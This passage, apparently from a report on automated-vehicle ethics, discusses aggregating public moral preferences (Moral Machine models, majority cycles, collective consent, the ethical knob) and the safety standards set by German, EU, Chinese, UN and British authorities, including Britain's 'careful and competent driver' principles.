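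probability that the voter prefers x to z = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two outcomes have equal scores, the probability is 50%. If x leads by 1, it is about 84%. The average model uses the mean of all the voters' weights. The team proved that, under the average model, the outcome with the highest score would win or tie under any common voting rule, so the car needs no separate election. That matters because a car about to crash has no time to consult a million models.

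Noothigattu and colleagues learned models for 1,303,778 people from 18,254,285 comparisons. They then tested whether the average model picked the same winner as a vote among a sample of the individual models. Over 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten.

These figures show that averaging the models loses little, but not that the models match the people they represent. Each person made only about 14 comparisons, fewer than the 23 weights the program had to estimate. In a simulation with ten weights, models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when trained on 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time when trained on 100. The team acknowledges the problem and mentions two remedies, which are to use a later technique that improves each person's model with everybody's answers, or to ask fewer people more questions.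 In a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff helped decide where donated food should go. Many answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. The same approach could work for passing distances, with cyclists and drivers from one city as the voters.

### What averaging does to a minority

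Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what this kind of averaging does to a minority. They assume two groups, each of whose members all agree, and treat each group's weights as an arrow of equal length. The angle θ between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree about half of all dilemmas, and at 180 degrees about all of them. If the minority's share of the population is α, the average arrow points at an angle φ from the majority's, where

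tan φ = α sin θ ÷ (1 − α + α cos θ)

The minority gets its way in φ ÷ θ of the disputed cases. Suppose cyclists are 30% of the voters and drivers 70%. The cyclists win about 26% of the disputes if the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas, but only about 13% if they disagree on five dilemmas in six (an angle of 150 degrees). The minority's share of disputes won is always smaller than its share of the voters, and the gap widens as the groups disagree more.

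That assumes honest answers. Drivers who realise that the cyclists are pulling the average away from them could claim to care less about cyclists than they really do. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence completely this way, and that it wins every dispute if the voting settles where neither group could gain by changing its answers. Voters can do this without conspiring if they know which way the average points and how large the groups are. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no reason to exaggerate, since their clicks controlled no cars, but they would have one if a manufacturer announced that it would use the results.

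Real groups are less uniform than the two in this proof. Feffer and colleagues say the problems do not simply disappear when members of a group differ, though their proofs do not cover that case. Taking the median of each weight instead would remove any individual's incentive to lie, but with two uniform groups the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest. Another method is to pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of being followed. But if a regulator made one draw for the whole country, one person with unusual preferences could decide how every car drives. If each car made its own draw, a cyclist could not predict how much room the next car would leave.

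### When majorities form a cycle

Voting can also fail to produce a winner at all. Suppose the public must choose among three policies for dividing risk:

- A: the car gives priority to its passengers.
- B: the car divides risk equally.
- C: the car gives priority to vulnerable road users.

Suppose the public is choosing among three designs: A puts passengers first, B balances everyone's risk, and C puts pedestrians and cyclists first. Three groups of equal size rank them A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. People in the last group might think that a car should have a clear priority, preferably pedestrians and cyclists, and that a car that balances everyone's risk would be too hard to predict.

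| Vote | Groups in favor of the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A-B-C and C-A-B | A wins two to one |
| B against C | A-B-C and B-C-A | B wins two to one |
| C against A | B-C-A and C-A-B | C wins two to one |

Whichever policy the government adopts, two thirds of the public would prefer a particular alternative. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. It arises even though each group in the example has a consistent ranking.

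Whoever sets the order of the votes can now choose the result. If the public first votes on A against B and the winner then faces C, C wins. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B.

The averaged model of Noothigattu and colleagues cannot produce a cycle, because it gives every outcome a number and numbers can always be ranked. But averaging does not remove the disagreement. Suppose each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third, and the groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of voters. For every 100 voters, A gets 101 points, B gets 100 and C gets 99. A wins, although 66% of voters prefer C to A. A manufacturer that published only the winning policy could truthfully say that the public had chosen it, but nobody would learn how narrowly it won or that most voters preferred C.

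Cycles may be rare on this question. If everyone sees equal risk as the compromise between the other two policies, nobody ranks it last, and a cycle is impossible. Discussion could therefore help by persuading the last group to accept equal risk as second best. Their ranking would become C-B-A, and B would then beat both of the others. Feffer and colleagues and Savulescu and colleagues both recommend deliberation, for instance in citizens' juries, alongside surveys or votes. Deliberation might leave people as divided as before, but it would at least let a cyclist tell drivers what a close pass feels like, which an averaging formula does not.

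### Asking what people could accept

A government could ask which policies people are prepared to live with, instead of looking for one winner. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of collective consent along these lines. Each voter rates the options and says which ones are acceptable. Society then consents to every option that it has no good reason to exclude, which could be all of them or none. Somebody else later chooses among any that remain.

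Dong and colleagues recognise three reasons for excluding an option. Too few people may accept it, it may come at a disproportionate cost to a minority, or a clearly better option may be available. For the second reason, they adapt a veto rule from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group that makes up a share s of the voters can block an option if

- every member finds it unacceptable, and
- every member prefers more than 1 − s of all the options to it.

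If cyclists are 20% of voters, they can block a policy if they all prefer more than 80% of the available policies to it. A united minority of that size can therefore veto roughly the fifth of the options it likes least. This protects cyclists much better than averaging does, without letting a single objector stop everything.

Dong and colleagues prefer a version that divides the size of the blocking group by the number of voters who accept the option, instead of by the number of all voters. If cyclists are 20% of voters and everyone else accepts a policy, the cyclists count as 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. This version also guarantees that a policy passes only if at least half the voters accept it.

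They tested their rules on the Moral Machine data, with 137 countries as voters. Each country had 24 weights, learned from its residents' answers. In each of 60 simulated elections, the options were 100 policies with random weights. In half of the elections, a country accepted the 20%, 30% or 40% of policies that scored highest by its weights. In the other half, it accepted any policy that agreed with it on more than half of the dilemmas it had a strong opinion about. In all 60 elections, all 137 countries accepted at least one policy.

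That result is mostly a consequence of how the team set up the test, not a solution to cultural disagreement. Countries in the Moral Machine differ mainly in how strongly they hold the same preferences, so their favorite policies should overlap. Treating each country as one voter also removes the disagreement among its residents, which is most of the disagreement. The team didn't ask countries or people what was acceptable. It counted each country's top 20% of 100 random policies as acceptable, and would have done so even if all 100 were terrible. Because the policies were random weights on the features of the dilemmas, one that every country accepts could still favor women or executives. Consent would also need a filter like that of Savulescu and colleagues, or a law that forbids weighing such traits.

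The theory does not remove the majority cycle either. Suppose each of the three groups finds only its last choice unacceptable, so two thirds of voters accept each policy. Under the original veto rule, a group can block a policy only if it prefers more than two thirds of the policies to that one. Each group prefers exactly two thirds of them to its last choice, so it cannot block anything, and all three policies receive consent. Under the version that Dong and colleagues prefer, each group's strength is one third divided by two thirds, or a half. That is enough to block its last choice, so no policy receives consent even though opinions are the same.

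For setting limits, asking people what they would consent to still seems better than asking what they prefer. A cyclist may have no opinion about how much weight a car's planning software should give to equality, but know that a car passing half a metre away is unacceptable. If a city asked cyclists, drivers and bus passengers what they could accept, it might find a range of passing distances that hardly anyone rejects, and engineers could work within it.

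### Letting the owner choose

A manufacturer could avoid aggregating the public's preferences by letting each customer decide. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a control that lets passengers choose among moral approaches to unavoidable accidents. The manufacturer would only have to provide the settings and make sure the car followed them. This respects passengers' autonomy and makes them answerable for their choice. An owner who picks a selfish setting might have to pay higher insurance premiums, or damages after a crash.

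The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller object that free choice would leave everyone worse off. As in the hypothetical town of a million people, a selfish setting helps each owner but puts everyone at greater risk once all owners choose it. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a single mandatory setting would be in everyone's interest.

The example assumes that all residents ride and walk equally often, so its conclusion does not hold for everyone. A resident who rides everywhere faces a risk of 10 in a million if all cars minimize deaths and almost none if all cars protect their passengers, but protecting passengers puts people who mostly walk in more danger. A mandatory setting is still justified, but for residents who always ride, the reason has to be fairness to pedestrians, since the setting does not serve their own interest.

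Takaguchi and colleagues argue the opposite, based on online surveys of 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan in 2021 and early 2022. Participants read that driverless cars would cut accidents by at least 90% and cost the same as ordinary cars. They chose among cars that always save the most people, always save the occupants, always save pedestrians, or decide at random.

| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
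| Most popular setting if all cars must have the same one | Save the most (55.3%) | Save pedestrians (54.6%) |
| Most popular setting to buy | Save the most (45.7%) | Save pedestrians (56.9%) |
| Would buy "save the occupants" if a young relative often rode in the car | 57% | 40.2% |
| Would buy "save pedestrians" if a young relative often walked | 50% | 74.3% |
| Likely to buy a driverless car, with no setting mentioned | 74% | 82% |
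| Likely to buy if every car had the setting shown | 47% (save the occupants) | 60% (save pedestrians) |
| Not likely to buy under any of the three fixed settings | 23.1% | 21.1% |

The same national difference appeared in what participants would pay. The average British participant would have needed a discount of about £10,700 to choose a car that saves pedestrians over one that saves the most people, while the average Japanese participant would have paid about £4,180 extra for the car that saves pedestrians.

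Takaguchi and colleagues see a "utility paradox" in these results. A rule that every car must save the most people could cost lives if it led people to keep driving themselves. The effect would be large if the figures are right. Suppose a country with no driverless cars has 1,000 road deaths a year, deaths are proportional to the number of cars of each kind, and driverless cars cause 90% fewer. If 74% of cars are driverless, 334 people die. If only 47% are, 577 die. Unavoidable choices between passengers and pedestrians are so rare that no crash setting could plausibly make up the difference. The team concludes that governments should consider letting buyers choose the setting, at least at first, and perhaps require a single setting once most human-driven cars are gone.

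The 74% figure is the weak point, because participants gave that answer before they had read anything about how the cars would behave in a crash. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that reading about crashes makes people less willing to use automated vehicles, so part of the fall to 47% may not come from losing a choice. Participants were also never asked how likely they were to buy a car whose setting they could choose. About 77% of British participants said they would buy a car under at least one of the fixed settings, which suggests that choice would help, but each question was based on all other cars having the same setting. Buyers might feel differently about a road full of cars set to protect their own occupants. The samples were small and drawn from paid online workers, and people often do not buy what they say they will. The paradox also matters less for robotaxis, whose passengers do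 not buy the car.

Savulescu is an author of both this study and the paper on reflective equilibrium. The earlier paper, from 2021, opposes letting individuals program their own cars and argues that "We should not let the market decide." The later one treats uptake as most important, so it accepts a setting that the earlier one condemned. Both positions are meant to save lives, and they differ mainly on how buyers would react to a mandatory setting, which better evidence could settle.

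It would not settle whether the buyer is the right person to choose. In both countries, participants' choices shifted towards whichever setting would protect their own relatives. That is natural in a parent, but pedestrians have relatives too and cannot choose the car's setting. An owner who sets the car to protect pedestrians over its occupants has a better claim to choose because the owner accepts the extra danger, although a child riding in the car has not accepted it.

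Some drivers already have a milder version of this choice. In October 2025, Tesla's release notes for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) introduced a profile called Mad Max, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing Hurry profile. A driver who selects it to save time may also increase the risk to people in other lanes, who have no say. This is the same trade between one person's time and another's safety as in the cyclist scene, and a driver can make it from a menu without anyone having described it as a moral choice. The profile is not an ethical knob in the sense of Contissa and colleagues, because it does not determine whom the car hits in a crash.

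## Standards set by public authorities

Governments have to decide which automated vehicles to allow on the road before the public agrees how those vehicles should behave. Some have forbidden software to choose between people on grounds such as age. Others require the software to drive at least as well as a particular kind of human driver, and leave engineers and inspectors to work out what that driver would do.

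### Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the German Automobile Club, a consumer advocate and a Catholic auxiliary bishop, but nobody from a cycling or pedestrian organization. After five plenary meetings, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. They ask engineers above all to keep dilemmas from arising, through better sensors and brakes, safer roads and defensive driving. For accidents that a vehicle still cannot avoid, they include these:

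- Accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.
- Never distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Do not offset victims against one another, although general programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the permission to reduce injuries, but the difference is probably when the decision is made. Engineers who choose a braking policy for a whole fleet do not know whom a crash will hurt, so a policy that reduces injuries can improve everyone's chances of avoiding harm. If a car steers into one person to save two others, it takes that chance away from the person it hits. This distinction is hard to maintain in software, because the car steers according to the fleet's policy.

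The rule about people who did not create the risk clearly protects a pedestrian on the pavement from a car that swerves to save its passengers. It is less clear whether a cyclist in the next lane or an oncoming driver counts as uninvolved.

The commission also doubted that anyone could program a choice between one life and another in an ethically unquestionable way. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court judges the driver afterwards, knowing the circumstances, whereas an engineer has to decide beforehand without knowing them. The commission therefore wanted an independent public agency to study real accidents and share the lessons.

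Ruling out age goes against the preference for sparing the young in the Moral Machine results. But the rule covers only unavoidable accidents, so a car can still take more care around children.

In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to let driverless vehicles move from trials to regular service, at first in designated areas. The federal government (Bundesregierung) set out this aim in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*. Section 1e of the amended Act requires a system that avoids and reduces damage. If some damage is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake, with human life first. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The section does not include the commission's rules on offsetting victims or on people who did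 not create the risk. Parliament therefore left open whether a car may consider how many people it would harm, and philosophers still disagree on this question.

### People inside and outside the car

The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) contains the recommendations that the Munich engineers followed. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, chaired the independent group that wrote it. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate a car's exact behavior in an unavoidable crash. It proposed judging that behavior by whether it results from how the car continuously distributes risk to make roads safer and protect road users more equally. It also wanted cars to adapt to vulnerable road users, rather than the reverse.

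Like the German Act, EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, forbids weighing people by personal characteristics when a danger to life is unavoidable. It also forbids a vehicle to prioritise the protection of people inside it over that of people outside it. A manufacturer therefore cannot get approval for a car that puts its passengers first, or for an ethical knob with a selfish setting, which settles part of the social dilemma that Bonnefon and his colleagues described.

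Inspectors will find these rules difficult to check in a system trained end to end, because nobody has written down how much weight it gives each outcome. They could, for example, run pairs of simulated crashes that differ only in one person's age and see whether the vehicle's path changes.

### China and the United Nations

China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines in July 2025 that cover the protection of life and assign responsibility by level of automation. A binding technical standard followed in August 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that the standard requires vehicles at levels 3 and 4 to be as safe as a "qualified and attentive human driver" doing the same task, and to avoid unnecessary risks to passengers and other road users.

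At level 3, the vehicle must monitor whether its driver can take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to do so, the vehicle must carry out a planned manoeuvre to reach the safest possible state. This gives the manufacturer some responsibility for an inattentive driver. It also requires a judgment about whose safety matters, since a car that stops in its lane may keep its passengers safe but block an ambulance.

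On 24 June 2026, a forum of governments adopted a UN regulation that sets a similar standard. A week earlier, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation document, quoted the draft as requiring automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027. Manufacturers will have to run a safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service and submit a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk.

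A manufacturer and a cyclist could easily disagree about which risks are unreasonable. The manufacturer might argue that a close pass carries a tiny risk, while the cyclist might argue that no risk is worth taking to save a stranger eight seconds. Appealing to the standard of a competent and careful driver does not settle this, because such drivers disagree about it too.

### Careful and competent drivers in Britain

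Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and use it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

Ministers chose the careful and competent driver standard after consultation had failed to produce agreement. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. In 2022, the commissions recommended leaving the choice to the transport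 secretary. When the government later proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

The Department for Transport considers the standard of a careful and competent driver higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. The Road Traffic Act 1988 uses almost the same words to set a minimum in British criminal law. It defines careless driving as driving that falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, so every motorist already has a legal duty to meet that standard, though many do not.

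The Act allows ministers to set a standard above the minimum, but the department proposes the minimum. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that exceeding the UN requirement would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes. Critics reply that the standard is unambitious for machines that don't get tired, and that it implies accepting the current number of deaths. The argument about delay holds only if early vehicles are safer than the drivers they replace. The department's evidence that they would be is mostly about Waymo, including a finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, and it concedes that other companies may do worse.

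Even a fleet that is as safe as careful drivers could increase the number of serious crashes. Suppose ordinary drivers have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles and careful drivers have 6. If automated vehicles drive 100 million miles that ordinary drivers would otherwise have driven, serious crashes fall from 10 to 6. But if half of the fleet's miles are new, because robotaxis drive empty between fares or attract people who would have taken the train, serious crashes rise from 5 to 6. The transport secretary must report every year on whether the Act's aims are being met, which should reveal such a rise, but only after people have been hurt.

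### Six public workshops

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops on how people understood "careful and competent". The researchers held one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester (urban), Stirling (semi-urban), and Acle and nearby villages in Norfolk (rural). In total, 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers took part. Participants discussed road safety, questioned an expert, sorted cards describing driving scenes and types of evidence, and completed surveys before and after the sessions.

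| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

The share who thought the same standard could apply to both human drivers and automated vehicles also rose, from 55% to 89%.

Much of this change probably came from how the researchers explained the phrase. Many participants had not realised that "careful and competent" meant better than average. They became more supportive after seeing a chart that put careful and competent driving at the top, as a "golden standard". The researchers equate this standard with the very best drivers, whereas the government claims in its consultation only that it is above average. Participants may therefore have approved a stricter standard than the one the government is proposing.

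Their concerns varied by place. People in Leicester talked more about pedestrians and reading other road users' body language. Non-drivers in Stirling mentioned snow and cars that drive too close to cyclists. Rural drivers wanted vehicles that could cope with farm machinery, animals and reversing on single-track lanes.

Whether people drove made at least as much difference. Most drivers in all three places thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent. None of the Leicester non-drivers did, and they described frequent crashes and impatient drivers. Rural drivers wanted automated vehicles to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and not to be so cautious that they frustrated others. Rural non-drivers wanted vehicles to follow the Highway Code very closely and break the law only to avoid an accident. The two rural groups would probably disagree about a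 car that crosses a double line to pass a parked van, even though both could call their preferred car careful and competent.

Each workshop had only 11 to 15 people, so these differences are only suggestive. The researchers did not try to measure how common each view was, and they recommend a larger, representative survey. Participants also seldom accepted excuses for a crash, and usually thought a careful and competent driver would have avoided the road incidents the researchers described. The government warns that expecting zero collisions is unrealistic, so support for the standard could fall after the first serious crash.

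### The ten draft principles

The draft principles of June 2026 describe how a vehicle should behave, which is also how workshop participants tended to describe good driving. Each leaves a decision to engineers or officials:

| Draft principle | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | When is it "necessary" to cross a solid line? |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times | How much comfort may the car give up to stop sooner? |
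| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | How fast may it pass a van that could hide a child? |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | How much extra room does rain require? |
| 5. Behave predictably | Should it copy local habits that bend the rules? |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | What increase in one group's risk is disproportionate? |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk | How long should it wait behind a cyclist? |
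| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | What should it do if an officer's signal is unclear? |
| 9. Operate only within its design limits | How uncertain must it be before it stops? |
| 10. Take account of the territory | Whose driving is a fair comparison? |

Principle 1 refers to the Highway Code, which advises drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. The Code also gives the greatest responsibility for reducing danger to people whose vehicles can do the most harm. Human drivers often ignore this advice, but under the draft, automated vehicles are expected to follow it. Britain therefore has a public standard for how much room a car should leave, whereas in the Munich planner this would depend on the weights. The Code has no similar figure for how long to wait.

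Principle 10 matters most for systems that learn from people. If a company uses data on human driving to show that its vehicle is safe, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. A company whose software learned to speed from its customers could therefore not defend the speeding by showing that those customers also speed.

Officials still have to decide how to tell whether a vehicle behaves correctly. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific definition of a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to begin training as a driving examiner. A test drive works well for checking ordinary driving but is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in ten million miles.

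ITS UK, an association for transport technology, supports the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government had apparently not published its response by early December. Parliament must approve the final statement, and the government expects the wider regulations to be in place in the second half of 2027.

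### Why Britain set no numerical target

One respondent to an earlier call for evidence and one workshop participant suggested a numerical standard, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or a safety record that matches the safest few per cent of them. The Department for Transport declined, arguing that early fleets will be too small to produce reliable statistics, that crash rates differ between types of road, and that some police forces' records are unreliable. A minister also has to authorize a vehicle before it has a record on British roads.

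Fatal crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a fleet is safe. If careful drivers have one fatal crash per 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without one before a regulator could be 95% confident that it was no worse. Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner, as in the Waymo study that the department cites.

These are good reasons to leave a number out of the authorization test, but weaker reasons to have no target later, when the transport secretary must assess the fleet's safety every year anyway. Without a target set in advance, a government that wants the industry to succeed could decide each year that the results were good enough.

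### Disproportionate risk to any group

Under Principle 6, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This rules out judging a fleet only by total deaths. A fleet that halved road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, a hypothetical from *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, would presumably violate the principle.

Smaller increases are harder to judge. Suppose automated vehicles cut deaths among car occupants from 80 a year to 40 but raise pedestrian deaths from 20 to 22. The consultation document states elsewhere that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which would rule out even two extra deaths. The word "disproportionate" in the principle could allow them. An official who cares most about the total number of deaths might accept the change, while one who thinks pedestrians should never be put at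 greater risk to make motorists safer would not.

Protecting each group had wide support among respondents to the call for evidence. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which summarizes the 80 responses, reports that 85% of the 59 respondents who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Opponents argued that the UN regulation already covered fairness or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety. The 65 organizations that responded included 11 safety and road user groups but no disability group.

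Some respondents feared that sensors would be worse at detecting wheelchair users, people with guide dogs, children or people with darker skin. Crash statistics might not show such a difference for years, because some of these groups are small. Officials would have to decide which groups to include and then test detection directly.

### Leaving out explainability

The draft has no principle on explainability, the ability to give an understandable account of why a vehicle acted as it did. The department thinks other parts of the regulatory system can deal with it better. Of the 61 respondents who answered a question about the department's proposed exclusions, 61% agreed and 26% disagreed. But the question also covered cyber resilience and the ability to drive without human monitoring, so the answers do not show how many respondents supported excluding explainability in particular.

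Those who wanted to include it argued that people need to understand a vehicle's behaviour to trust it, and that without explanations it would be harder to oversee ethical decisions or ensure fairness. The workshops give limited support to the argument about trust. Rural non-drivers wanted clear explanations of how vehicles handle unusual situations. But when the Department for Transport's researchers asked all participants which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of 84 chose independent certification, 16 real-world outcomes, and only six clear explanations of how the system works.

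The argument about oversight is stronger. Inspectors can check most of the principles from a car's behaviour alone, but compliance with principle 6 also depends on whether a vehicle is "seeking to minimise" risk to its occupants and others. A few test drives cannot show this for a learned system. If a car hits a cyclist, investigators will also need to know whether it failed to detect her or detected her but gave her too little weight, because the two faults need different remedies.

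### Whether the standards resolve the disagreement

The bans on particular reasons settle some disputes, at least in law. Many people think a car should spare a child before an adult, but German and EU law forbid this. The EU rule also forbids cars that put their passengers first, which some people would rather buy. Manufacturers can't override these decisions by citing a survey, but people who disagree know what was decided and can campaign against it.

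On this reading, Britain's principle 6 rules out the view that only the total number of casualties matters, although it does not define how much a group's risk may rise.

Authorities can also be read as having mostly set moral disagreement aside by agreeing on conduct. A utilitarian, a Kantian and someone with no theory can all accept that a car should slow down near a hidden crossing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an incompletely theorized agreement when people agree on what to do but not on why. Traffic law has always depended on such agreements. Drivers stop at the same red light for different reasons, and the junction works without anyone having to reconcile them.

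Setting disagreement aside lets officials authorize vehicles without choosing a moral theory and change a rule when evidence improves. The danger is that people agree only on a phrase. Rural drivers and non-drivers in Norfolk can both accept "careful and competent" and still want different conduct at a double line. An engineer or inspector then has to choose between them, probably with less public scrutiny than the question would get in Parliament.

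Other authorities also deal with values that safety standards don't cover. Under the Act, robotaxi services need the consent of local taxi licensing authorities. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers congestion, accessibility and job losses alongside road danger. Vehicles that satisfy all ten national principles could still be unwelcome if they add empty cars to the streets or put taxi drivers out of work.

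Both readings are partly right, but they fit different kinds of rule. The bans give definite answers about very rare crashes. For everyday driving, the comparison with a human driver leaves most disputes unresolved until someone turns it into a specific requirement. The Highway Code's 1.5 metres is such a requirement, and a cyclist can check whether a car has kept to it without technical knowledge.
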